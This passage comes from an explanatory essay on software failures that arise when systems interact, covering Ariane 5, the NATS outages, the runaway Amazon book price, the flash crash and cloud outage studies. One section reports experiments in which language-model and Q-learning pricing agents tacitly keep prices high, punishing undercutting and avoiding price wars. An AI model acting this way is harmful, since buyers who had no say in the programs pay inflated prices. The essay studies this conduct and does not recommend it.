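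Others objected to the promotion of a particular language. Dewar, an advocate of Ada, the language of the inertial software, agreed that clear interface requirements are valuable. But he found the argument for Eiffel "entirely unconvincing", since almost any extra care at this point would have prevented the crash. Jézéquel, who collected Dewar's comments and others on a web page, replied there that the article had been less ambitious than its critics thought. He wrote that contracts were neither sufficient nor strictly necessary, but that it was necessary to check a component's specification before using the component in a new context.

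Hardly anyone in the dispute would disagree with this weaker claim, and the Board's findings support it. Lions writes that the specification of the inertial units should have declared the operating limits imposed by their design, and that this would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. The declaration would not have had to be in the code, or in Eiffel. Someone would still have had to compare the declared limit with the new trajectory, and a specification can prompt that comparison without guaranteeing that it happens.

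According to Le Lann, the failure of the first Ariane 5 cost 1.9 billion French francs, then about $370 million, and delayed the programme by a year. Jézéquel and Meyer cite media reports that put the loss at half a billion dollars.

### One flight plan, two shutdowns

Backups meant for hardware failures remain in use, and in August 2023 one failed in much the same way as Ariane's. NATS, the company that provides most air traffic control in the UK, uses a program to prepare airlines' flight plans for its controllers. On 28 August, a public holiday, the program and its backup both stopped within about 20 seconds of receiving a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by an independent panel that the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) commissioned, explains how this happened.

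A flight plan lists waypoints, which are named positions along the route. Eurocontrol, the organisation that coordinates air traffic across Europe, had added extra waypoints to this plan before it reached NATS. The NATS program then looked for the part of the route inside UK airspace:

1. It found the point where the aircraft would enter UK airspace.
2. It looked for the exit point, accepting only waypoints that were also in the airline's original plan. It rejected the first two candidates, which Eurocontrol had added.
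3. The next candidate was Deauville, in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan contained DVL, so the program accepted it. But that DVL was Devil's Lake, in North Dakota, which has the same code.
4. According to the program's result, the aircraft would leave UK airspace long before entering it. The program raised an exception and disconnected itself, so that it would not send corrupt data to controllers.
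5. The backup took over, received the same plan, made the same mistake, and disconnected itself too.

Staff then had to enter flight plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of the usual 800 or so in a busy period. Restarting the program did not help, because the system that delivered its messages kept each plan at the front of its queue until the program confirmed that it had processed it. After a shutdown, the program could not send a confirmation, so each time engineers reconnected it, it received the same plan and stopped again. The panel found that both systems were behaving as designed. NATS's engineers contacted the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, more than four hours after the failure began, and the manufacturer estimated that it found the solution within 30 minutes. The CAA estimated that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and the panel put the likely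 total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

NATS and the manufacturer told the panel that the backup was mainly meant to handle hardware failures and broken connections. The manufacturer agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have prevented the backup from receiving a plan that had already stopped the first system. NATS uses different software in the primary and backup systems for its most safety-critical work, such as radar, but sees cost as the main obstacle to doing this more widely. NATS also defended the shutdown on the grounds that the program could not determine whether one plan or many were faulty. The panel still thought the system should have been designed to set the plan aside and carry on.

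This case differs from Ariane's because the software did not meet its specification. NATS's design document had provided for waypoints with the same code, but the manufacturer left the necessary logic out of the program. NATS's own investigation concluded that the system "acted as it should", which is true of the shutdown but not of the search for the exit point. The incident therefore began with a component failure, which the identical backup could not contain. The repeated shutdowns that followed were an interaction between two systems that worked as designed.

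In June 2024, NATS tested the program's original 2018 version and found that it would have passed the troublesome plan to staff and carried on with the others. That version had a separate check for nonsensical routes, which NATS had not known about. The check was missing after the manufacturer substantially rewrote the program in 2021 to accommodate a change in Scottish airspace. Its loss makes the case more like Ariane's, in which engineers kept old code without examining what had made it safe.

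NATS had already had a similar failure in a different system. *NATS System Failure 12 December 2014* (Walmsley, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that compared the number of controller and supervisor roles in use with a limit of 151, when the correct limit was 193. The mistake dated from the 1990s and did no harm while the number stayed low. On 11 December 2014, NATS added military roles, which brought the number to 153. The next day, someone unintentionally put a workstation into "Watching Mode", a leftover from training that controllers did not need, which triggered the check. The primary system shut down, and the backup processed the same command and also shut down. As on Ariane 5, a function that nobody needed caused a failure when changed conditions exceeded an old limit. NATS estimated that the failure affected up to 230,000 passengers that afternoon and evening.

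NATS reports that, before the 2023 failure, its program had processed more than 15 million flight plans since September 2018 without causing a delay. Counting that failure, the rate is one such stoppage in more than 15 million plans, or one in just under five years of operation. The rate over time is more relevant to passengers, because a single bad plan stopped the processing of all the others.

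Neither figure would be reliable after a change in the routes, the software or the systems around it. The software's successful flights on Ariane 4 had the same weakness as evidence, because none of them tested what would happen if the horizontal bias went above 32,767.

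## Programs that react to each other: book prices, markets and learned pricing

In the spring of 2011, two rival booksellers on Amazon, profnath and bordeebook, used pricing programs that reacted to each other. Nobody had the job of making the programs work together, as somebody did for Ariane's inertial units and main computer, which were parts of one rocket. As far as anyone can tell from the prices, each program set its own price by multiplying the other seller's price by a fixed number.

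### The book about flies

Michael Eisen, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, learned of the prices when a member of his lab tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on how fruit flies develop. Amazon listed 15 used copies, from $35.54, and two new ones at more than $1 million each. Eisen kept returning to the page until he had worked out the pattern, which he describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

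Both rules make commercial sense. Eisen assumed that profnath had a copy and wanted to slightly undercut every other seller. He guessed that bordeebook had no copy and was relying on its better customer ratings to attract an order. After a sale, it would have to buy the book from someone else, so its price had to be well above profnath's.

A full round multiplies bordeebook's price by 0.9983 and then by 1.270589, which together make 1.2684. The price therefore rises by about 27% a day and doubles roughly every three days. Wired's *How A Book About Flies Came To Be Priced $24 Million* (2011) gives bordeebook's price at the first sighting as $2,198,177.95, from which one can calculate the rest:

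| Rounds since first sighting | profnath, calculated | bordeebook, calculated | bordeebook, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | $2,198,177.95 |
| 1 | $2,194,441 | $2,788,233 | nearly $2.8 million |
| 2 | $2,783,493 | $3,536,675 | $3,536,675.57 |
| 10 | $18,651,741 | $23,698,697 | $23,698,655.93 |

After ten rounds, the calculation is only about $41 off, which rounding in the multipliers can explain. The dates also fit, as Eisen watched the prices from 8 to 18 April, according to January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), which quotes CNN.

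On 19 April, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. Under the same two rules, the price would take 51 rounds to climb back to $23.7 million, so the original climb may have gone on for weeks before anyone at either company noticed. Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found the price rising again, at $237.19 on 23 April. No whole number of rounds under the old rules would raise either reset price to that figure, so at least one seller had probably changed something.

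If one seller multiplies its rival's price by *a* and the other multiplies by *b*, each round multiplies both prices by *ab*. Prices grow exponentially if *ab* is above 1 and shrink towards zero if it is below 1. With profnath's multiplier at 0.9983, any markup by bordeebook above about 0.17% would have made prices rise. If both sellers had used 0.9983, prices would have halved about every 204 rounds. The outcome depends on the product of the two multipliers, so neither seller could have predicted it from its own multiplier alone.

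Eisen points out that the programs had no built-in sanity check on their prices. A cap in either program would have stopped the climb. If profnath's program had been capped at $200, its price would have stayed there and bordeebook's would have stopped at $254.12. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) notes that many commercial pricing tools let sellers set such limits. But a cap would not have returned prices to normal, because both new copies would have stayed at the highest prices it allowed while used ones sold for $35.54.

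The case shows the mechanism clearly, but it may not count as an accident. Eisen reports no sale at the inflated prices, so there is no known loss apart from any ordinary sales the two sellers missed. Each seller could have specified its own program's behavior, but no document covered what the two programs should do together, so we have only common sense to judge the $23.7 million price wrong.

Eisen thought there must be other spirals of this kind, but he had no count of them. Automated pricing, which made them possible, was common. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, in which over a third of the vendors had automated their pricing by 2015.

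### The crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets keep better records than booksellers, and a runaway market price can cost people money within seconds. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The index recovered most of the loss within about 15 minutes.

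The official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, which the US futures regulator (CFTC) produced with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and released that September. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes its findings at length. Share prices had been volatile all day when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a bet on the value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company used a program that was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how little time the sale took.

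A seller might choose such a rule to avoid swamping the market, since high volume usually means that many people want to buy. But much of the volume that afternoon came from high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. They first bought the contracts and then traded them rapidly among themselves. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

A simplified calculation shows when the selling in such a loop keeps growing. Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times within a minute. Selling 1,000 contracts adds 1,000*m* to the volume, and in the next minute the program sells 9% of that, or 90*m* contracts. That is more than 1,000 if *m* is above about 11. At lower values, the loop still adds to the selling, but each addition is smaller than the last. The condition has the same form as the booksellers' *ab* > 1, except that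 *m* depends on what hundreds of other traders do.

By 2:45 p.m., the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of that morning's level. The exchange's software then halted E-mini trading for five seconds, as its rules required when a chain of automatic orders could push the price too far. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise. The pause worked much as a cap would have for the booksellers, but it covered only the E-mini. Falling prices for individual shares set off more automatic sell orders, and few buyers remained. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, so someone selling a $40 share could have received $16 or less.

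Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade, with the account that made it. They found that the most active high-frequency traders traded in the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before. These traders and the slower intermediaries never held more than about 6,000 contracts between them, far fewer than the fund wanted to sell. These findings fit an interaction accident, in which familiar behaviour had a new effect because the surroundings had changed. However, they do not independently support the official account, because the regulators had drawn on an early version of the study.

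Others dispute the fund's role. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund's program only offered contracts and waited for buyers, and that it made most of its sales after the price had hit bottom. Nanex put more weight on delays in the price feeds. A later study cited by Kirilenko and colleagues found that about half of the fund's orders were of a kind that executes immediately, which contradicts the claim that the program only waited for buyers. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". Whatever the fund's share of the blame, its program followed a fixed rule. Nobody has published a full account of the software other traders were using, so the crash can only partly be counted as a case of conventional software.

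### Counting very fast price jumps

We can't estimate how often crashes happen from a single one, but smaller crashes are common enough to count. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, found 18,520 jumps in US share prices in which the price moved at least ten times in the same direction, by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds. The data ran from January 2006 to February 2011, according to Gizmodo's *A New Digital World Is Emerging That's Too Fast for Us*, so there were about 14 jumps per trading day across the market.

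Johnson and colleagues attribute the jumps to programs crowding into the same strategies. They observe that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to recognise checkmate, so people can hardly influence anything that happens faster. The sizes of the price jumps follow one statistical pattern when the jumps last more than a second, but depart from it when shorter jumps are included. In their model, *N* traders choose among 2^(*m*+1) strategies based on the last *m* price movements (a different *m* from the one above). Very fast programs have no time to consider a long history, so *m* is small. If *m* is 3, there are 16 strategies, and 1,000 traders will average more than 60 per strategy. Traders using the same strategy then buy or sell at the same time without having planned it. Price swings grow in proportion to *N* when traders crowd together like this, but in proportion to the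 square root of *N* when they are spread over many strategies.

Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, offer a more mundane explanation. The United States has many competing exchanges, each with its own list of offers. A rule bars traders from taking a worse price on one exchange while ignoring a better one at the top of another's list, but it does not protect offers further down. With an "intermarket sweep order", a trader sends small orders to take the best offers on every exchange and, at the same time, a large order that goes down the list on a single exchange. The price there can plunge even though better offers remain further down the lists elsewhere.

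They examined how the exchanges had marked the trades in 5,140 of the jumps, from the four most volatile months. Sweep orders had started 67.85% of these jumps, and exchanges automatically forwarding parts of an order had started another 4.64%. They could not classify the remaining 27.51%. In one case, in October 2008, the price of Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6% in less than 400 milliseconds and then recovered. The last 57 of the 58 trades involved carried the sweep mark.

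Johnson and colleagues had argued that a regulation was unlikely to be the cause because upward and downward jumps were about equally common. This makes it less likely that the cause was a rule that treats falling prices differently, such as a restriction on betting against a share. But it does not weaken Golub's explanation, because the protection of best offers applies equally to buying and selling. The sweep marks, however, show only which orders moved the price, not why someone sent them. A program might have sent a sweep order in reaction to another program, and Golub and colleagues think high-frequency traders were probably responsible.

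More recent data suggest that most jumps need no chain of reactions. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, studied 100 heavily traded US shares in each of two years and found 526 jumps in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. A single change in the best offer was often almost large enough to count as a jump by itself, and the gap between buying and selling prices had usually begun to widen beforehand. They conclude that jumps usually happen because offers are briefly scarce, often because traders have just cancelled theirs. An ordinary order then moves the price a long way, and it makes little difference whether a person or a program sent it.

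Those counts come to about 5 jumps per share in 2014 and 15 in 2021. The 2021 rate falls to about 10 without the 444 jumps in American Airlines shares on 28 January, when a rush of buying forced traders who had bet against certain companies to buy too. Golub and colleagues found that the jumps did some damage. The gap between buying and selling prices on the affected exchange widened from an average of 0.46% in the minute before a jump to 1.32% in the minute after. But nobody has shown what most of the jumps cost anyone, and if Henrichs and colleagues are right, many of them involve one order and an empty list, with no programs reacting to each other. Counting all 18,520 as interaction accidents would overstate the baseline, probably by a great deal.

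### Programs that learn to price

The market data do not show which traders used fixed programs and which used learned ones. Researchers know this in pricing experiments because they build the sellers themselves. The best-known experiments on learned pricing, by Calvano and colleagues, used a method called Q-learning.

A Q-learning seller keeps a table with a row for every combination of recent prices and a column for every price it might charge next. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit that will follow from charging that price in that situation. Most of the time, the program chooses the price with the highest estimate in the current row. Occasionally, it picks a price at random, because it can learn about a price only by charging it. After each round, it corrects one cell:

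new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate in the next row)

The learning rate α sets how much weight the newest result gets, and δ, which is below 1, sets how much future profit counts relative to current profit. For example, if α is 0.1, δ is 0.95, the old estimate was 100, the seller has just earned 10, and the best estimate in the next row is 110, the new estimate is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (10 + 0.95 × 110), or 101.45. Nobody tells the program what customers want or how the rival will behave, and nobody instructs it to match prices or keep them high.

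Calvano and colleagues had two such sellers compete repeatedly in a simulated market until their behaviour settled, running 1,000 sessions for each set of conditions. Fish and colleagues later used the same market and give its demand formula, from which one can calculate the competitive and monopoly prices. Each unit costs a seller 1 to supply. The competitive price, at which neither seller could earn more in a single round by changing its own price, is about 1.47. The monopoly price, which would maximise the sellers' combined profit, is about 1.92.

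The programs typically settled somewhat below the monopoly price and well above the competitive one, and they kept prices there by punishing price cuts. When one seller cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, and then both gradually returned to the earlier level. This works because the punishment makes undercutting unprofitable. At the monopoly price, each seller earns about 0.34 per round. A seller that undercuts its rival can earn 0.41 for a single round, but if the rival then drops to the competitive price, both earn only 0.22. The seller that undercut gains 0.07 once and loses about 0.11 in every round of punishment. Prices were lower with three or four sellers, but still substantially above the competitive level.

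Calvano and colleagues emphasize the punishments because high prices alone can have another cause. Earlier researchers had found that simple learning programs charged too much even when they had no memory of past prices and so could not punish anyone. Those programs had failed to find the most profitable strategy. The distinction matters in competition law, since a firm would soon replace a program that performed poorly. It matters less for counting accidents, because customers pay too much in both cases.

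Either outcome is an interaction accident only if we count the buyers' loss. Both sellers' programs do what their owners asked, which is to raise profit, and the harm falls on buyers, who had no part in specifying the programs. The owners have no reason to want this fixed, unlike the owners of the first Ariane 5 or the Therac-25.

The experiment's main weakness was that the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning. At one price change a day, as in the fly book case, 100,000 rounds would take 274 years. At one a minute, they would take about ten weeks, but few shops can learn much about demand in a minute. Calvano and colleagues say that prices began to rise long before the programs finished learning, but they left the question of speed open. Critics also said that a rival could easily exploit such a program.

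### Language models as sellers

Fish and colleagues set out to test programs without these drawbacks, so they had large language models, the kind of learned system behind ChatGPT, set the prices. Such a model is already trained when a shop starts to use it, and the shop can instruct it in ordinary English. The task was the same in each of 300 rounds. The model received the cost of the product, results from up to 100 earlier rounds and the notes it had written in the previous round, and it had to return a price. The researchers told it to maximise long-run profit, but they did not mention collusion or price wars, or tell it that its competitor was also a program.

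In one experiment, two sellers based on GPT-4, a model from 2023, competed on price under two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One version repeated that the seller should not do anything to undermine profit. The other mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. A firm's lawyer would probably not object to either version. Prices ended above the competitive level with both. They were much higher with the first, sometimes even above the monopoly price, and the sellers' profits came close to the most that any pair could earn.

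Fish and colleagues searched the models' notes for a reason for the overpricing. Of more than 88,000 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affect prices, they returned a run to an earlier round, replaced the seller's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it continue. The seller then charged substantially more than it had the first time. This is good evidence that such plans raise prices, but they may explain only part of the overpricing, because so few sentences mentioned price wars.

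GPT-4 is now an old model, but Fish and colleagues report in the August 2026 version of the study that the result also holds for the more capable GPT-5.2. The result held when there was random noise in the market, when demand for the two products was unequal, and when the two sellers used different algorithms.

Other work suggests that the outcome depends on details of the sellers and the market. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) objects that most studies use identical or nearly identical sellers in very simple markets. One difference it examines is patience, which matters because the threat of punishment deters only sellers that care about later rounds. In Calvano's market, permanent punishment would deter a seller from undercutting the monopoly price as long as the seller valued the next round's profit at about 40% or more of the current round's. A real firm that needs cash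 this month might value later profit less than that. However, Fish and colleagues still found high prices when they told their sellers to discount the future.

Whether learning leads to high prices also depends on the method. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) tested several methods that try out prices and favour those that have earned the most. Most of the methods stayed at competitive prices however many sellers there were. One, UCB-T, kept prices high when every seller used it, although less so as sellers were added. In a market of ten sellers, some using UCB-T and the rest another learning method, prices rose above the competitive level only if most used UCB-T. A shop that buys a learned pricing program therefore can't tell from the program alone whether its customers will overpay, just as bordeebook couldn't tell from its multiplier alone.

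### What fixed rules do to prices

These experiments measure learned programs against a theoretical competitive price. Without them, shops would use fixed rules, which can also keep prices high.

The simplest example is a program that always copies its rival's price, quickly enough that customers never see a difference. In the market that Calvano and colleagues used, the rival would then set the price for both sellers. It could not win customers by cutting its price, because the program would cut too, so its best choice would be the monopoly price of 1.92, at which both earn 0.34 instead of 0.22. The copying program learns nothing, and the rival could be a person. Customers would do at least as badly as they did under Q-learning, which took hundreds of thousands of rounds to reach its result.

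Another fixed rule is to undercut the other seller until that is no longer possible, then jump back to the maximum price. Suppose two sellers take turns undercutting each other by $1, from $20 down to $11, and then start again at $20. The average price over the cycle is $15.50. Without the jump, the price would have stayed at $11, so customers pay about 40% more on average under a rule that looks aggressive.

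*Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) describes an experiment in which people design such programs for a simulated market, with a bonus payment at stake. The seller that wins the "Buy Box", the default offer on Amazon, has the advantage. Participants can choose from ready-made strategies, including the rule with the jump. Their instructions warn that constant undercutting can start a race to the bottom, and suggest matching a competitor's price after losing the Buy Box or raising one's own after winning it. The Q-learning programs had to learn this by trial and error. Although the advice is not a measurement, it shows how easily a person can write restraint into a fixed rule.

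Evidence from real shops does not yet separate the effects of learned pricing from those of fixed pricing rules. Fish and colleagues cite field studies that support concern about pricing algorithms in general. They also cite Adams, Fang and colleagues, who found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing than at other firms. But the adopters may differ in other ways, such as being better managed or facing less competition. Even if the tools did cause the faster growth, a well-chosen fixed rule might have had the same effect.

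### Runaway prices and quiet overpricing

Learning may replace runaway prices, such as the book listed at $23.7 million, with small overcharges that last for years. There is good reason to expect fewer runaways. The booksellers' programs ignored whether anyone was buying. A program that learns from profit would earn nothing from a book priced at $1 million, so it would try another price. In the market that Calvano and colleagues used, a seller charging 5 instead of 1.47 would lose practically all its customers.

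But the experiments could hardly have produced a runaway, whatever the programs learned. A Q-learning table has a limited number of columns, so its designer sets the highest price in advance. Fish and colleagues included text in their instructions to deter the models from pricing above a certain ceiling. Both limits act as the cap that the booksellers lacked. A fair comparison would also cap the fixed programs, which would then reach a price that is too high and stay there. We cannot tell from these results how much of the difference comes from learning and how much from the cap.

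The two kinds of outcome also differ in how likely people are to report them. Any visitor to Amazon could see that the fly book's price was absurd. A price of 1.92 where competition would have given 1.47 is about 30% too high, but it looks ordinary to anyone who doesn't know the seller's costs and the demand for the product. Calvano and colleagues note that collusion is notoriously hard to detect from prices and that firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works. Collections of reported incidents will therefore include the runaway prices and miss most of the overpricing, whether the pricing programs are fixed or learned. The experiments can't fill that gap in an overall estimate, because they show the share of simulated markets in which prices ended up too high, but not how many real markets are like them.

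## How often conventional software fails through interaction

Cloud providers owe their customers an explanation when services go down, so Google, Microsoft and Amazon publish reports on their serious outages. Researchers have gone through these reports to see how many outages came from interaction.

### Public reports of cloud outages

For *Fail through the Cracks*, Tang, Bhandari and colleagues (2023) read 55 incident reports: 20 recent ones from Google Cloud, 20 from Microsoft Azure, and all 15 outage summaries that AWS had published. They looked for cross-system interaction failures, in which two systems are mismatched although each is correct by its own specification. They excluded dependency failures, where one system goes down by itself and another cannot cope without it, and failures caused by systems competing for the same hardware.

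This definition is narrower than the definition of an interaction accident, because the mismatch must be between independent systems. The race between Amazon's two Enactors happened inside one system, so it might not qualify.

Eleven of the 55 outages met the definition, which is 20%. With a sample this small, a standard 95% interval runs from about 12% to 32%. One of the eleven disrupted YouTube and Gmail, among other services:

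1. Google had a monitoring system that reported how much computing capacity its User-ID system was using. A monitor that was no longer registered reported a usage of 0.
2. A separate quota system, which decided how much capacity each service could have, read the 0 as the load to expect.
3. The quota system therefore reduced the User-ID system's quota.
4. The User-ID system still had its normal work to do, but no longer had the capacity for it, and it failed. Services that relied on it then had trouble too.

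The monitor reported zero whether the service was idle or the monitor had stopped measuring, so nobody could tell which from the number alone.

The interval of 12% to 32% accounts for chance variation but not for misjudged cases. Tang and colleagues had to rely on judgement because the reports gave few details, and only four of the eleven mentioned a change to the code that handled the interaction.

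The choice of reports may matter more. Providers usually publish only their most severe incidents, and eight of the eleven failures also disrupted services outside the system where they began. If interaction failures spread more easily than others, they will be overrepresented in public reports. For example, if they made up 5% of all failures but were five times as likely as other failures to lead to a public report, they would make up about 21% of the reports, close to the share Tang and colleagues found.

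### Bug reports from open-source software

Tang and colleagues also write that interaction failures are common in open-source systems, and give a figure of 37%. The figure comes from a collection of bug reports that other researchers released in 2014, which labels issues that might involve more than one system. Tang and colleagues examined 105 issues with this label and classed 39 as cross-system interaction failures, so the 37% is a share of issues already marked as possible cases.

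Their own, newer sample has the same limitation. They chose seven programs that companies often run together to store and process data, and searched for serious, resolved issues whose title or summary named at least two of them. They found 1,428, drew 360 at random, and classed 120 of these (33%) as interaction failures. If one issue in ten named at least two programs, these failures would be about 3% of all issues, plus any interaction failures whose title and summary named just one program.

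The 120 cases are more useful as evidence of how such failures happen. In one case, Spark, a program for analysing data that often reads files from a storage system called HDFS, failed on compressed files. HDFS reported the size of these files as −1, while Spark checked that every file's size was zero or more. The developers changed Spark's check to accept −1. Any other program that expects a real file size from HDFS could still fail in the same way.

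Another case involved a feedback loop like the booksellers'. Flink, which processes streams of data, requests "containers", or portions of computing capacity, from a program called YARN. Flink repeated its request every 500 milliseconds until YARN responded. When a job needed many containers, YARN took longer than that, so Flink requested all the outstanding containers again, plus more. The extra requests slowed YARN further, and the total exceeded 4,000.

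Of the 120 failures, 89 showed up as crashes. Tang and colleagues point out that people are less likely to notice and report silent failures, so the collection probably contains too few of them. Developers rarely test for mismatches between systems. Only 6% of Spark's integration tests, which check how parts work together, involved another system that Spark depends on. When Tang and colleagues wrote data through Spark or Hive, a related database system, and read it back through various routes, they found 15 discrepancies, even though developers had fixed many earlier ones.

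### Inside Azure

A company's internal records include incidents that are never publicly reported. *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2019) covers every high-severity incident with a software bug as its root cause at Microsoft Azure over six months in 2018. There were 112, and some did not affect outside customers. Bugs caused about 40% of high-severity incidents, so there were about 280 in all.

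In about 24 of the 112 incidents caused by bugs (21%), different parts of the software disagreed about the format of their data. These mismatches made up about 8% of all high-severity incidents. All but one of the mismatches involved more than one process or machine. In a typical example, a service that used to return an empty list when a search found nothing starts returning a "not found" error, and programs that expect a list stop working.

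Timing bugs made up another 13% of the 112. Many were races between machines that shared stored data, such as firewall rules, and so resembled the race at Amazon. Timing bugs and data-format mismatches together caused about 14% of all high-severity incidents. Microsoft used tools that catch many other timing bugs before release, so a company with weaker testing might have a higher share.

Some of these incidents may not be interaction accidents. If the service's documentation specified an empty list for unsuccessful searches, the new error violated the specification, and the incident began with a component failure. If the documentation didn't cover unsuccessful searches, neither side broke a rule, and the incident could be an interaction accident. Liu and colleagues sorted the bugs by what went wrong in the software, so their categories don't show which incidents were interaction accidents.

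### Outages that outlast their cause

Some outages continue after engineers have removed the trigger, because the overload sustains itself. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) calls this a "metastable failure". In the paper's example, a database can answer 300 requests per second. Adding a cache, a store of recent answers, takes care of 90% of requests. The service can then accept 3,000 requests per second, because only 300 reach the database.

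If the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 requests go to the database, ten times what it can handle. Requests then time out before their answers can refill the cache, and users' programs retry, adding to the load. Even if the database and the cache are both working by this point, the overload continues because it prevents the cache from refilling.

A case at Twitter shows how hard it can be to stop such a loop. During a test on a busy day, engineers raised the load on an important service to a peak at minute 48. Requests began to queue and take up memory, so the program spent more time on garbage collection, which frees memory it no longer needs. That left less processor time for the requests, so the queue grew. Operators reduced the load at minute 83 and again at minute 106. The load was then more than 20% lower than before the peak, but the queue was more than 50% longer and the success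 rate was still falling. The service recovered only after a restart.

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures, though some could only be classed as plausibly metastable because the reports lacked detail. The Twitter case brought the total to 22, from 11 organisations. In a shorter article about the study, they call these failures "relatively infrequent". By contrast, at least four of AWS's 15 major outages over about a decade (27%) were metastable. The samples are small, but the difference suggests that interaction accounts for a larger share of the worst outages than of ordinary ones.

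The 27% can't simply be added to the 20% that Tang and colleagues found. Each group studied 15 major AWS outages, probably many of the same ones, and Tang and colleagues' definition includes metastable failures that occur across systems.

Metastable failures are also hard to classify. Huang and colleagues write that the root cause is not a specific bug or hardware failure, but about 45% of the triggers they list were engineers' mistakes or hidden bugs. Many of these outages would therefore count as component failures if classified by trigger, but as interaction failures if classified by what kept the service down. The AWS outage of October 2025 is hard to classify for the same reason, because a race condition started it but the backlog of server leases prolonged it.

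Engineers can now recognise metastable failures more easily than they can prevent them. *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, a later paper published by Amazon, reports that better recognition has not yet made them predictable.

### Spacecraft and aircraft

Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* lists 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023 in which software behaved unexpectedly and different code might have changed the outcome. Two NASA teams collected every case they could find with credible documentation. Thirty-nine involved spacecraft or launch vehicles, and the rest include aircraft and missile incidents, a power blackout and an AWS outage. The list partly overlaps with the cases already described, since it includes the Therac-25 and Ariane 5.

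Prokop judged that 40% of the incidents came from missing code, meaning that the software had no code to handle the situation. She classed 16% as "unknown-unknowns", which the project could not reasonably have foreseen. She attributes another 16% to ordinary programming errors in her abstract but 18% in her results, and the higher figure matches the ten incidents marked this way in her table.

These categories overlap. All nine unknown-unknowns in the table are also among the 22 cases of missing code, so the two categories together come to 40%, not 56%. The low share of programming errors fits Leveson and Turner's view that most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements.

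The share of incidents classed as missing code does not measure how many were interaction accidents, however. Prokop classes Ariane 5 as a programming error, although its inertial units did what their specification required. The Mars Climate Orbiter was lost in 1999 because NASA used metric units and the spacecraft's builder, Lockheed Martin, used US ones. Tang and colleagues call this a classic cross-system interaction failure, but Prokop lists it as a data error. Prokop classes the Mars Polar Lander, whose software treated a signal from its unfolding legs as a touchdown, as missing code. Finding the share of interaction accidents would require reclassifying all 55 incidents from the accounts of each.

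The results also depend heavily on which incidents are listed and who classifies them. *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace* (Prokop, 2023), an earlier version, lists 47 incidents and classifies 30% as missing code and 20% as unknown-unknowns. Missing code therefore accounts for 14 incidents in the earlier list and 22 in the later one (40% of 55). If the later list only added incidents, either all eight new ones involved missing code or Prokop reclassified some of the old ones.

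In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, Lutz (1993) studied errors that engineers had found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft, rather than famous losses. She counted 87 safety-related errors in Voyager's software and 122 in Galileo's. In 52% of Voyager's errors and 47% of Galileo's, the software had the required function but performed it incorrectly. The rest were missing operations, wrong conditions or limits, and "interface faults", in which the software interacted incorrectly with another component.

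Interface faults made up less than 48% of the errors on Voyager and less than 53% on Galileo, because those figures also include two other categories. Lutz traced the interface faults overwhelmingly to poor communication between teams, often between programmers and the engineers responsible for the whole system. The missing trajectory data on Ariane 5 was a similar communication gap between the supplier and the rest of the project. But engineers found the errors Lutz studied before they could do harm, so her counts show how many dangerous faults a project may have to remove, not how many accidents it will have.

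### How many conditions it takes

Perrow's accidents grow out of small failures that happen to coincide. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) counted the conditions that must coincide to trigger a software failure. Some failures need only two conditions. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a microwave oven that fails when the power is on "High" and the timer is at 20 minutes. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) describes a device that failed when its altitude setting was 0 metres and its flow was below 2.2 litres per minute.

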